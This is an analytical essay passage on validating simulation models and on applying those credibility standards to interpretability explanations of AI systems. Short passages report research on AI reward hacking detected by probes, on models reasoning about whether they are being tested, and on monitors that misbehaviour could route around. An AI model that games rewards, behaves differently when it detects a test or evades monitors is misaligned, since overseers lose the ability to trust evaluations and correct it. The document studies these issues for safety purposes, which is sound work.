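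### Data centres on the power grid

The framework has also spread beyond medicine. When a fault briefly lowers the voltage on a power grid, data centres may switch to backup power to protect their computers. If many do so at once, the grid has more electricity than it needs. On 22 July 2026, one fault in the eastern United States led data centres to drop about 3,800 megawatts of demand. Grid operators now use models to check whether data centres will stay connected during faults.

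*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews 160 documents for evidence supporting data-centre load models. It counts a validation as successful only if the engineers fixed the model in advance, tested it on an event they had not used to build it, and met a criterion they had set beforehand. None of the documents reported a successful validation for a model of a specific data centre.

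In one study, the standard model with its default settings was wrong by 112% for a deep voltage dip and 22% for a shallow one. Adjusting the model to each dip separately reduced the errors to 9% and 6.6%. Cheerla classifies this as calibration because the researchers never tested the settings from one dip on another.

Even a perfect match to one voltage dip could leave a model's settings uncertain. Suppose the voltage falls to 60% of normal for a tenth of a second and a data centre disconnects. Its equipment might disconnect whenever the voltage stays below 90% for a twentieth of a second, or only when it stays below 65% for nearly a tenth. Either setting would explain the disconnection, but only the first would also cause one during an equally brief dip to 80%. Data from a second dip of a different depth and length can help to distinguish them.

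Cheerla adapted V&V 40 and a NASA standard into eight questions about any claim that rests on a model:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the context of use stated? | The claim is on hold |
| Can readers trace the evidence to a specific site and event? | The claim is on hold |
| Did someone measure at the place the claim is about? | The claim has to become narrower |
| Is the thing tested the same as the thing the claim is about? | The claim has to become narrower |
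| Were the parameters fixed beforehand, and can the data determine them? | The claim is conditional |
| Did the test use a new event of the right kind? | The claim is conditional |
| Are the uncertainties stated? | The claim is conditional |
| Was the acceptance criterion set in advance? | The claim is conditional |

A claim about a facility's behaviour also goes on hold if no measurement supports it or if the only measurements contradict it. For instance, a test of one computer's power supply may support a claim about that power supply, but a claim about the whole data centre would stay on hold.

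The review shows that the ideas make sense outside medicine and can expose a gap in the evidence, but not that following them improves decisions. Cheerla classified the documents alone and presents the eight questions as a proposal rather than a tested standard.

### Ratings, excuses and borrowed evidence

One objection is that the procedure depends on ratings that rely on judgement, and the people who choose them may want their model to pass. The FDA does not deny that judgement is involved. At its webinar, the agency's engineer Brent Craven called the justification for how much testing is enough "somewhat subjective" and pointed out that V&V 40 has no formula for a model's final credibility.

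Hennigs and colleagues cite later tests as a reason for rating the respiratory model's influence medium and also for rating the consequence low, so the same tests lower the model risk twice. There is a case for the low consequence rating, since the FDA wants manufacturers to consider how likely harm is as well as how serious it would be, and later tests make harm less likely. But if the team had rated the consequence medium, as Park and Lee did for the rib plate, the model risk would have been medium, and relying on four patients would have been harder to defend.

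Defenders can reply that people make these judgements anyway, and that the framework requires them to write down their judgements and reasons, preferably before seeing the results. An outsider can then object to a particular rating, as above, which would be impossible if the team had only reported that its model was "validated". This is a good reply, but it works only if someone independent reads the reasons and can reject them. A regulator can do this for a medical device, but if no regulator reviews a model, the ratings may be little more than the developer's opinion of its own work.

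Another worry is that a developer could keep narrowing the stated use until a model with a false mechanism passed. In its early slides, ASME advises that engineers who can't carry out their testing plan might need to redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the amount of evidence they need.

Narrowing a model's stated use is often the honest response to weak evidence, and it fits Parker's view that a model need only be adequate for its purpose. It causes harm when people forget the restriction, or when developers add it after a failed test and present the model as a success. Writing down the context of use and the criteria before testing helps with the second problem because it makes any later change visible.

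However, the device framework can require the right evidence about a mechanism only if the question of interest includes that mechanism. The framework defines credibility as trust in predictions, and a manufacturer may not need to provide any evidence of plausibility. M15's recommendation about structure goes further, but applies only "when relevant". A false mechanism that reliably predicts cracks may be acceptable if the question is whether an implant will crack. To explain *why* it cracks, the developer needs evidence that distinguishes the proposed mechanism from its rivals.

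Finally, people may treat evidence that a model suits one use as evidence that it suits another, particularly once the model has a reputation for being credible. All three documents guard against this by tying the assessment to a stated use, and M15 recommends a separate table for each question of interest. Park and Lee state that their results apply only to titanium rib plates of the type they tested, under one kind of bending, and that any other use would need further work.

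It is not always obvious when a use has changed. Changing the number of holes in a plate looks like a small step from the tested design, and it may well be one, but the evidence for that comes from the simulation itself. The equipment a model represents can also change while the model and the question stay the same. Cheerla describes data centres that altered their protection settings after a fault, so that a model with the old settings no longer described the installed equipment. Engineers would then have to test the model again.

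## Expert review of the situations a model represents

An engineer who works at a data centre could spot outdated protection settings in a model of the centre, even if the model still matches the old records. This kind of check is face validation, where people who know the real system judge whether a model looks right. Goerger reported in *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* that face validation was the most common way to validate military models of human behaviour in 2003.

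"Looks right" can refer to three different things:

- **Situations.** Do the simulated situations include the ones that matter?
- **Structure.** Are the model's parts, and the connections between them, plausible?
- **Behaviour.** Does the model do what the real system would do?

A model can be valid in its concept but not in its behaviour, or the reverse, so *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012) treats the two kinds of validity as separate topics.

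Suppose a hospital simulates its emergency department, and the average wait in the simulation is 90 minutes, the same as in the records. A nurse who watches the simulation might notice problems that comparing the averages would not reveal. The simulation might never include a night with only one doctor on duty, which is a missing situation. It might show patients going home before their test results arrive, which is an impossible state. Or it might have half the real number of patients and half the real number of doctors, so the average is right but the conditions are unrealistic.

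More data from the same source may not help, because the data can leave out the same situations that the model leaves out. Law (2022), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, gives the example of a military field test, where troops behave differently than in combat and there is no battlefield smoke. A simulation could match every measurement from the test and still be wrong about a battle.

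### Walkthroughs, scenarios and blind comparisons

Experts can review a model's structure before anyone has programmed it. Law recommends a structured walkthrough, which goes like this:

1. The modellers write down their assumptions, simplifications and data sources in a document that non-programmers can read.
2. They send it to the experts and to the people who will use the results.
3. Everyone meets, preferably away from the office, and goes through the document point by point. They move on only when everybody accepts that a point is correct and detailed enough.
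4. The modellers correct the document and then write the program.

In one study of a transport system, the experts at the meeting found that a significant percentage of the assumptions supplied by the company paying for the study were wrong. The team had to collect new information and hold a second walkthrough. Law thinks a walkthrough may be the most important check for a system that does not exist yet, because there are no records to compare the model with. Experts make mistakes, so he advises asking at least two about any important part.

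Experts can review the list of planned scenarios and add any that are missing. They can also try the model out. Goerger describes reviews in which an expert gives orders to simulated forces, or changes the conditions, and judges whether the response is realistic. An expert can look for problems this way, but can try only a small fraction of the possibilities, because even simple human behaviour involves a very large number of possible actions.

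To check a model's behaviour, modellers sometimes use a version of the Turing test. They give experts real and simulated records without labels and ask which are which. In a study of motorway traffic, for example, the modellers showed an animation of their simulation next to an animation made from aerial video of the real road. If the experts can tell the difference, their reasons show the modellers what to fix.

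A test in which experts can't tell which record is real means less than one in which they can. Suppose an expert can pick out the real record 70% of the time. With only six pairs, this expert has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right, which would look like guessing.

Reviewers may also approve a model because it is well presented, and an impressive animation can hide false assumptions. Law tells of a newly promoted manager at a candy-packaging plant who knew nothing about the simulation, saw an animation of it and said, "That's my system!" The model immediately became credible in Law's sense, which is that decision-makers accept it. The medical-device standard uses "credible" for trust based on evidence.

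The opposite mistake is to reject every surprising result. If experts already knew exactly what the output should be, nobody would need the model.

### A driver model that crashes

Some self-driving cars are designed to predict how nearby drivers will react to them, using a model of human driving. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, propose checking such a model in three steps:

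1. **Choose the situations.** Take recordings of real traffic and select every example of a relevant type, such as all lane changes. Picking examples by hand would remove the variety that makes the test worthwhile.
2. **Check the tactical behaviour.** See whether the model makes the same manoeuvre as the human driver.
3. **Check the operational behaviour.** Where the model makes a manoeuvre that people also make, see whether it does so in a similar way, for instance with similar safety margins.

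A single error score can't replace the second step. Two cars, each two metres wide and centred in neighbouring four-metre lanes, have two metres between them. A prediction slightly more than two metres off to the side therefore puts one car into the other. A prediction 20 metres off along an empty road is harmless, but a score based on distance rates it about ten times worse.

Siebinga and colleagues tried their procedure on a model copied from an existing controller. In the model, a driver maximises a reward for keeping up speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. An algorithm estimates the weight of each from a person's driving. Drone recordings of German motorways provided 5,581 changes to the left lane. The algorithm failed on 2,302, which left 3,279 fitted models.

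The team then put each fitted model back into the situation it had learned from and gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. Every human driver had changed lanes, but the models did so in 40.2% of cases. In 18.1% they stayed behind the car in front, in 26.7% they hit another vehicle, and in 15.0% they left the road.

The lane changes were also too risky. At the moment of crossing, the models were on average 0.85 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for people. The models were closing in much faster. If neither car had changed speed, a typical model would have hit the car in front in about two seconds, and a typical person in about five.

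Many of the crashes happened because the model's penalty for getting close to another car was too small. The penalty applies when a driver enters a fixed zone around the other car. People often enter this zone when they change lanes, so the algorithm could fit their behaviour only by making the penalty small. This did little to discourage collisions, and the model stayed in its lane and ran into the car ahead. Someone who knows the research on driving might have objected to the fixed zone beforehand, because people respond to how soon they would collide as well as to distance. Siebinga and colleagues recommend building time to collision into the reward.

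The team drew on published research on drivers to decide what to measure, rather than holding a meeting of experts. This makes the check easy to repeat and avoids the quirks of individual reviewers, but nobody independent reviewed the choice of situations. The team left out changes to the right lane because German drivers have to return to that lane when it is free, and the reward includes no such rule. This was fair to the model, but a driving instructor would want to know how a self-driving car would cope with drivers who follow that rule.

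The team notes that its own set-up may have caused part of the failure, since each model learned from a single lane change and planned only a fifth of a second ahead. The team also set no limit for acceptable error, because the error a car can tolerate depends on its controller.

### How reliable are the reviewers?

The best-known evidence on reviewers' biases comes from Goerger's (2004) doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Validating computational human behavior models*. Goerger concluded that bias significantly affects how experts judge urban combat skills. Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004) describe the experiments in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*.

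The reviewers were 182 US Army lieutenants and captains with experience of urban warfare. They watched simulated soldiers attack and defend a 28-building village copied from a real training site. They then answered 159 questions adapted from the checklist the Army uses for real soldiers. The researchers told some officers that the action came from a live exercise and others that it was a simulation. Each officer answered on one of three scales: pass/fail, five points or seven points.

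The researchers looked for four patterns:

| Type of bias | What counted as a sign of it | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | No clear verdict on at least 20% of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring | Keeping to an early verdict in more than 90% of later answers, despite a mixture of good and bad performance | 30 (16%) |
| Confirmation | An overall rating that did not follow from the ratings of the parts | 55 (30%) |
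| Contrast | A swing from lenient to harsh, or the reverse, partway through | 5 (3%) |

Ninety-seven officers (53%) showed at least one of these patterns. The proportion did not differ significantly between officers who believed they were watching real soldiers and those who did not.

The officers also disagreed with one another, and the researchers judged the spread of answers inconsistent on 50 of the 159 questions. The ratings also depended heavily on the scale. When the officers rated the soldiers' individual skills overall, the two groups using pass/fail averaged 0.82 and 0.92 out of 1, while the four groups using finer scales averaged between 0.48 and 0.67. Some of this gap arises because an officer who finds the soldiers barely adequate has to give them full marks on a pass/fail scale. But a sponsor could still make a simulation look better by choosing the scale.

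Some of these "biases" may be good judgement, so the figure of 53% doesn't show that half of all experts are unreliable. One officer gave a verdict on only 16 questions because he felt the simulation gave too little information. This counted as performance bias, but he may have been right. An officer whose overall rating is lower than the average of its parts may reasonably think that one fatal mistake outweighs ten things done well.

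This matters because Goerger and colleagues then removed the 97 officers and recalculated. The average rating of the soldiers' skills rose from 0.68 to 0.80, so leaving out the "biased" reviewers made the simulation look better. The remaining officers' average discrepancy from the researchers' answer key was about half as large, but that is an improvement only if the key is correct.

The proposed remedies are more convincing than the exclusions:

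- Train reviewers with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, and hold practice sessions.
- Describe what each point on the scale means.
- Let reviewers give more weight to the parts they consider important, so that the overall rating follows from the rest.
- Use software that warns reviewers when their ratings conflict and lets them change or justify the ratings.

Asking a reviewer for a justification seems better than excluding them, because their reason might reveal a fault in the model. The study tested only one of these remedies, the choice of scale.

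According to Goerger's earlier paper, the person in charge of validation normally chooses the reviewers, often partly by availability, and usually works for the model's sponsor. A sponsor who wants a model to pass could therefore choose sympathetic experts as well as a generous scale. The reviewers also rarely received special training.

Hydrologists have tested agreement between experts on a larger scale. For *In Defense of Metrics* (2023), Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues showed 622 participants graphs of a river's measured flow alongside simulations from two unnamed models. Participants chose the better match or called the two equally good or equally bad. They made 14,586 comparisons, covering 13 models.

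In a smaller second round, several people rated the same graphs. A rater's answer matched another rater's 43% of the time on average, and matched the majority of the others 51% of the time. Choosing at random among the four answers would give 25%. The team also looked for contradictions, such as preferring model A to B, B to C and C to A. They found none in 66% of the sets of three related comparisons, compared with 48% for random answers.

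Gauch and colleagues then trained one algorithm to predict the participants' answers from 14 standard scores and another to predict them from the full graphs. The first was right 51% of the time and the second 50%. The scores therefore seem to capture everything in the graphs that experts consistently care about. The team concludes that hydrologists should trust a set of scores more and use visual judgement mainly as a sanity check.

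This is a strong argument against asking experts to grade curves, but it applies only to judgements of behaviour where the real record is available for comparison. Nobody asked the participants whether the test period included the kinds of flood that matter or whether the models represented soil and snow sensibly. The model they liked best, which won 86% of its comparisons, was a neural network that had learned to predict river flow from data, without equations for the processes involved. Their preference is reasonable for forecasting, but it shows that experts can prefer a model's behaviour without endorsing any mechanism.

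Experts' time is therefore better spent reviewing a model's situations and structure, where there is often no score that could replace their judgement. To review the situations, they need to know the particular case as well as the general field. The National Academies' *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) argues that a model of human behaviour in military settings has to fit the specific task, because people's training and knowledge are also task-specific.

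Face validation by experts works best alongside other evidence. Bharathy and Silverman (2012), in *Holistically Evaluating Agent Based Social System Models*, simulate political leaders and factions in countries such as Bangladesh and Thailand, where data are scarce. They combine expert review with checks of the model's structure and comparisons with real events. They also describe a common shortcut, in which researchers interpret a simulation's output as a story and consider the model validated if the story resembles what happened. A good storyteller could probably find such a resemblance even if the model were false.

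### When an explanation looks sensible

Some of this applies directly to AI. A doctor can judge whether the prompts used to test a medical chatbot resemble what patients write. Patients misspell the names of drugs, leave out symptoms and ask about two problems at once, and a doctor can point out that the test prompts include none of this without knowing anything about neural networks. The indirect-object task would have benefited from a similar review. Anyone who reads stories knows that they often involve more than two people, and one of the circuits for that task did much worse when a third person appeared.

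Judging the explanation itself is harder. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes four criteria for explanations of medical AI. The researchers all work at the FDA, but their paper is not official guidance.

| Criterion | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the explanation stay the same when the input changes slightly? | Rotate the image or lower the X-ray dose |
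| Plausibility | Does it match what an expert would point to? | Compare the highlighted area with the tumour |
| Fidelity | Does it match how the network reached its answer? | Scramble the network's parameters and see whether the explanation changes |
| Usefulness | Does it help people do their job? | Have doctors do the task with and without it |

Fidelity is another name for faithfulness. Of the four, only plausibility depends on whether the explanation agrees with expert knowledge of the disease. A clinician who says an explanation "makes sense" is judging its plausibility.

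Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on a network that detects lesions in mammograms. They used 150 synthetic images, half of them with a lesion, so they knew where each lesion was. Two methods produced heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. One method removes parts of the network to see what they contribute, and the other summarises the network's overall activity. Both methods' heatmaps changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and the angle of the image, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. The method that removes parts did better on both plausibility and fidelity.

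An explanation can meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. Lago and colleagues imagine a flawed network that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting this information would correctly show what the network uses, even though it would be implausible as an explanation of the disease. The COVID-19 networks that relied on markers in X-rays actually had this kind of flaw.

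The reverse is more dangerous. Suppose a network relies on the marker, but the heatmap highlights a cloudy area in the lung. A radiologist would approve of the explanation because it matches what they would say themselves, and might then trust the network at a hospital that uses different markers. More experience with lungs would not help them notice the mistake.

Lago and colleagues want plausibility and fidelity tested independently, but the order they recommend makes this harder. They would test an explanation method for consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, and study it with doctors only if it passes all three. A method that correctly exposed a flawed network could fail the plausibility test before anyone tested its fidelity. The order makes sense for choosing what to show doctors once developers know that the network relies on the right features. If they don't yet know this,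 they should test fidelity before plausibility and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a reason to investigate the network.

Usefulness can't show whether an explanation is true either. A heatmap that happens to mark the tumour will help a doctor find it even if the network used something else. But studies of usefulness can reveal harm. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading medical images did worse when they saw deliberately incorrect computer marks, and another in which a more elaborate kind of explanation made people take 140% longer to answer questions. Lago and colleagues set no threshold for any of the criteria because the right one depends on the application.

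Explanations of language models can also look sensible for the wrong reasons. Researchers often have an automatic system describe what each feature of a sparse autoencoder responds to, and score how well the description fits. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared these scores for trained Pythia language models and for versions with random parameters, which had learned nothing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The scores were similar in many settings.

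A random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature can respond reliably to the names of cities, for example. The description "cities" would be accurate and easy to understand, but it would not describe anything the network had learned in training, and an expert who read only the description could not tell. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks, which can expose this problem.

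### Who is an expert on a network's internal states?

Goerger's earlier paper distinguishes several kinds of expert who can review models of human behaviour. Soldiers can judge whether simulated soldiers act realistically, psychologists can compare the behaviour with research on people, and neurologists can judge whether a model's components react like the parts of the brain they represent. He added that a behaviour model built as a neural network was very difficult to judge by anything other than its outward behaviour. Researchers can now intervene on a network's internal states, but that doesn't mean anyone can recognise a correct explanation by looking at it.

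The emergency nurse can spot an impossible state because she has seen thousands of real patients and has often found out when she was wrong. Interpretability researchers have studied many activations, but they rarely learn whether an explanation of a trained language model was right. If an intervention pushed a network into an abnormal state, most researchers would see nothing unusual in the activations.

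These researchers know a lot about methods, including how removing or patching a component can mislead, so they are well qualified to review the assumptions behind an explanation. In a walkthrough of the indirect-object circuit, for example, they would probably ask why the team left every multilayer perceptron intact and which other circuits it had compared. They could work from the list of assumptions that Lin and Liu want in every paper.

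One could test whether researchers can also judge the explanation itself. Reviewers could look at a network with a planted mechanism, compare the true explanation with a false one that has a similar faithfulness score, without labels, and say which they believe. If they did no better than chance, their sense of plausibility would deserve little weight in networks whose mechanism is unknown. If they did well, that would justify some trust in their judgement of similar trained networks.

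## Whether these standards should govern explanations of AI behaviour

Before engineers rely on a simulated implant, they have to state what they will use the simulation for and how much harm a mistake could do. People could judge explanations of neural networks in the same way. They would accept an explanation for a declared use, rather than as simply correct, if the evidence was strong enough for the risk and people who knew the setting had reviewed the test situations.

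### The argument for the proposal

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A good score supports an explanation only under the conditions of the test, and only against rivals that would have scored worse.
2. Different uses depend on different parts of an explanation.
3. A mistaken explanation does much more harm in some uses than in others.
4. Strong evidence is expensive, so nobody can demand it for everything.
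5. A score can't show whether the tests included the situations that matter, but people who know the setting often can.
6. So people should accept an explanation only for a particular use, ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm, and have someone review the test situations.

A score has to be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. In the indirect-object task, for example, many different circuits pick the right name, but one of them did much worse when the sentence mentioned a third person.

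Joshi and colleagues suggest how researchers might match an explanation to its use. Suppose researchers are studying how a network represents politeness. To sort polite replies from rude ones, they only need a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two groups, and many representations meet that requirement. To make the network more polite by adjusting its activations, they need to know which group of directions carries politeness. To edit one specific piece of knowledge, they need to isolate its individual elements. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question how little is enough for each task in practice.

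A fully correct account of a network would serve every use, but nobody has such an account of a language model. Even the explanation of the much-studied indirect-object circuit leaves out what the multilayer perceptrons do.

The number of trials needed to gather evidence also grows quickly. He, Wu and colleagues needed at least 110,000 to rule out every pair of attention heads in a network.

Matching evidence to risk requires people to estimate harm in advance, and they may get it wrong with a new technology. But setting a single standard for every use also requires guessing about harm, and making the same guess for a research idea as for a medical device.

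The premise about reviewers is the weakest. A doctor can name the kinds of patients that a set of test prompts leaves out, because doctors have met those patients. Nobody has long experience of AI agents working together in large numbers, so reviewers may not know which situations are missing.

### An invented error signal

Suppose a chatbot has answered 10,000 questions about medicines, 200 of them wrongly. Researchers say they have found a signal in the network's activations that tracks whether an answer is wrong. In this invented example, the signal flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

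| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

The signal is informative because flagged answers are wrong 27% of the time and unflagged answers about 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% of answers overall. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how informative the signal is, since it classifies 94.9% of the answers correctly, while a signal that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

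Whether the signal is good enough depends on what people do with it. Consider three uses, assuming that a pharmacist who reads an answer always spots an error:

- **Suggesting hypotheses.** Researchers read the flagged answers to learn which questions the network finds difficult. Almost three in four flags are false alarms, but a false lead only wastes time, and the researchers will test any idea before relying on it.
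- **Choosing answers for review.** Pharmacists have time to check 670 answers. If they picked them at random, they would find about 13 errors. With the signal, they find 180.
- **Releasing unflagged answers unchecked.** Pharmacists currently check all 10,000 answers, and the company wants them to check only the 670 flagged ones. This saves 93% of the work, but 20 wrong answers now reach patients.

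The signal misses the same 20 errors in both cases. If pharmacists can check only 670 answers anyway, they would probably have missed most of those 20 without the signal. If they currently check every answer, patients receive the 20 wrong answers because of the signal. In the medical standards' terms, a wrong answer has the same consequence in both cases, but the signal has much more influence in the second.

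Now suppose people start asking about new topics, where the signal detects only half of the errors. The error rate and the false alarm rate stay the same.

| For every 10,000 answers | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 180 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 100 |
| Flagged answers | 670 | 590 |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Overall accuracy of the signal | 94.9% | 94.1% |

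Pharmacists who use the signal to choose answers still find far more errors than the 12 or so they would find by choosing 590 at random. But a company that releases unflagged answers now sends out five times as many wrong ones, even though the signal's overall accuracy has dropped by less than a percentage point.

A test set that mixed the topics could also hide the problem. If a tenth of the questions were on new topics, the signal would catch 86% of the errors overall. A pharmacist reading the test questions might notice that few were about children's doses or recently approved drugs, and ask for a separate score on those.

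### When evidence of the mechanism matters

If the company can collect answers on the new topics, it can test the signal without knowing how it works. Checking 1,000 of those answers by hand would turn up about 20 errors. If the signal caught only half of all errors, it would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching 18 or more of those 20. A benchmark drawn from the new topics would therefore expose the problem.

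The mechanism matters when nobody can run that test in advance. Suppose the signal has two possible explanations. In one, the network computes several candidate answers, and the signal measures how closely matched they are. In the other, the signal responds to rare words, which happened to be common in the questions the network got wrong. Both explanations fit the results on familiar topics.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) offers a useful rule. When several explanations remain credible, an assessor should ask whether each would justify the same action. Using the signal to choose answers for review is probably justified under either account, because pharmacists who followed it would still find more errors than if they chose at random. Releasing unflagged answers is not justified if the signal responds to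 rare words, because it would then miss errors on any new topic that people discuss in everyday language.

Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by rewriting questions that the network answers correctly to include rare words, then checking whether the signal appears. They could also change the activations to bring two candidate answers closer together, which should strengthen the signal only if it measures competition.

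Knowing the right account would also help the company predict where the signal will fail. If the signal measures competition between answers, it will miss errors where the network has no competing answer. Suppose doctors recently lowered the recommended dose of a drug, but nearly all the training data gives the old one. The network might state the old dose with no competing answer, and the signal would not flag the error. The company could then check recently changed recommendations by hand, even if the test contained none.

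Evidence of the mechanism can also matter in other situations:

- **The network changes.** If developers train the network to produce fewer flags, it may stop producing the signal while still making the errors.
- **The claim is about the cause.** A company that tells a regulator why its chatbot gave a dangerous answer needs more than a signal that tends to accompany such answers.
- **Somebody wants a guarantee that a behaviour won't occur.** A network may be able to produce the behaviour by a route that the monitor doesn't cover.

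Joshi and colleagues accept that a method that merely works may be good enough for exploration. They argue that in safety-critical uses, people also have to know when it will stop working. They point to detectors that failed on unfamiliar data and to edits to a network's knowledge that disappeared when someone rephrased the question.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its training reward by cheating. The company built probes, which are simple classifiers that read the signal from a network's activations. If a person checks whatever the probes flag, a signal that accompanies cheating may be enough. Treating unflagged behaviour as honest would also require evidence about forms of cheating that nobody has recorded yet.

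### Objections to the proposal

Mukundan and colleagues ask for a declared use of the explanation, which can be narrow even when the model is general, such as "choose answers about medicines for a pharmacist to check". This answers a developer who might object that a language model that can write code, summarise medical records and help with homework has no particular use to declare. They also divide the responsibility. The provider of an AI system would document its abilities and known limitations, while the organisation that deploys it would show that the evidence applies to its own setting, since a hospital, for example, can describe its patients and procedures even if the developer can't.

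Deciding which tests are representative is harder, because people can type anything into a chatbot, and what they type next depends partly on its last answer. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an average score can't serve as a guarantee unless someone can justify the link between the test conversations and future ones. Where nobody can, they would accept narrower claims based on scenarios, provided the claims state which tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions they cover.

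OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the same difficulty from a developer's side. OpenAI can't test a model in every environment, so it combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. The fixed tests can mislead. Models that did a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

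OpenAI also warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A new model may be able to distinguish a test environment from real use where its predecessor could not. A declared use should therefore name the version of the network, and a new version should require a new assessment. This will be a heavy burden for developers who release models every few months, but they can reuse any evidence they can show still applies.

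Another complaint is that the medical standards are too lenient for networks. Researchers can run the same prompt thousands of times, record every activation and overwrite any of them, whereas device manufacturers have no comparable access to a patient's lungs. This is a good reason to adapt the standards rather than copy them. For high-risk uses, the adapted standards could require developers to search for a rival explanation that scores equally well, then run an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. They could also require developers to test their method on a network with a planted mechanism and on one with random parameters.

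More experiments don't always mean better evidence, though. An intervention can push a network into a state it never reaches by itself, and even many interventions on familiar prompts may not show how it behaves on unfamiliar ones. Outside reviewers also need access to the network's activations, which only the developer can provide for many commercial systems.

Qualified reviewers are scarce, and many of the people who understand these methods work for AI companies. Matching scrutiny to risk eases the shortage of independent reviewers, because many uses would not need outside review. Mukundan and colleagues consider independent assessment warranted when the consequences are severe, when people dispute the assumptions, or when the institution has incentives that make its own review hard to trust. Reviewers can also divide the work, with pharmacists checking whether the questions resemble what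 patients ask and interpretability researchers checking the assumptions behind the interventions.

Asking the pharmacists whether the explanation itself sounds right would be a mistake. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that, when deciding whether to trust an explanation of an AI system, laypeople relied on how faithfully it represented the system, while experts in the subject relied on how well it matched what they already knew. Dividing up the work doesn't remove the shortage either, because a high-risk use still needs somebody independent who understands interventions on networks.

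The standards could also become a formality. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how a developer could mislead without making a false statement. They studied three networks that diagnose lung diseases from chest X-rays. All three networks scored almost perfectly on a standard measure of accuracy. They drew heatmaps with two methods, before and after a final stage of training, and scored how much the highlighted areas overlapped, with 1 meaning complete overlap.

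| Network | Overlap using LayerCAM | Overlap using Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.78** | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | **0.69** |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations according to LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does according to the other method. A company selling a product based on InceptionV3 could report only the LayerCAM result. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the method, and they want anyone who claims that a network's explanations are stable in general to test several methods. These requirements would be harder to evade than a vague request for "stable explanations", which a company could satisfy with a favourable number.

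Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. Reviewers need time, expertise, independence and access to the evidence. Limits on use also have to appear in the software and in staff procedures, because a restriction recorded only in a technical document may change nothing. A reasonable test of the procedure is whether it ever leads someone to reject or restrict a use. Even a procedure that passes this test might not improve decisions, and Mukundan and colleagues say that researchers still need to study whether it does.

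Some scientists want to know how a network works without planning to use the answer, and it would be silly to make them invent a use. But a scientist who claims that certain attention heads copy names still needs evidence that rules out other roles for those heads, even if a mistake would do little harm. People should be more confident in an explanation before relying on it when the risk is higher, but the kind of evidence they need should depend on what the explanation claims.

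These standards should govern when people may rely on an explanation, not when researchers may publish it. A circuit can be worth publishing even if several others fit just as well, provided the researchers present it as tentative. Problems arise when others treat it as established, for example by using it as the correct answer in a benchmark. That is a new use of the explanation, so anyone who relies on it this way should assess the evidence again.

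### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The debate over these standards resembles a disagreement about the aims of interpretability research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to work out a network's full method from its parts. They now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and judge their progress by measurable results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which are problems researchers can test on today's models as stand-ins for important safety challenges.

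Anthropic has used a task of this sort to test a tool that translates a network's activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers then had AI agents investigate a network deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those using the comparison methods.

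Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is weak evidence unless we can rule out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, a tool might detect deliberately trained misbehaviour because that training leaves unusually clear traces, but miss misbehaviour that arises by accident. Pragmatists can test the tool on more varied networks, but this improves the evidence only if the new networks differ in ways that matter.

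Leo Gao defends the ambitious approach. He wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and regards the search for them as a long-term bet. He expects a deep understanding of a network to carry over better when the models change.

Both sides are partly right about the error signal. Pharmacists can use it to find more errors without knowing how it works, so demanding a full explanation first would do harm. But a company that wants to release unchecked answers on topics it can't sample needs some of the understanding that Gao is looking for. Until researchers can provide it, the company should keep having pharmacists check the answers.

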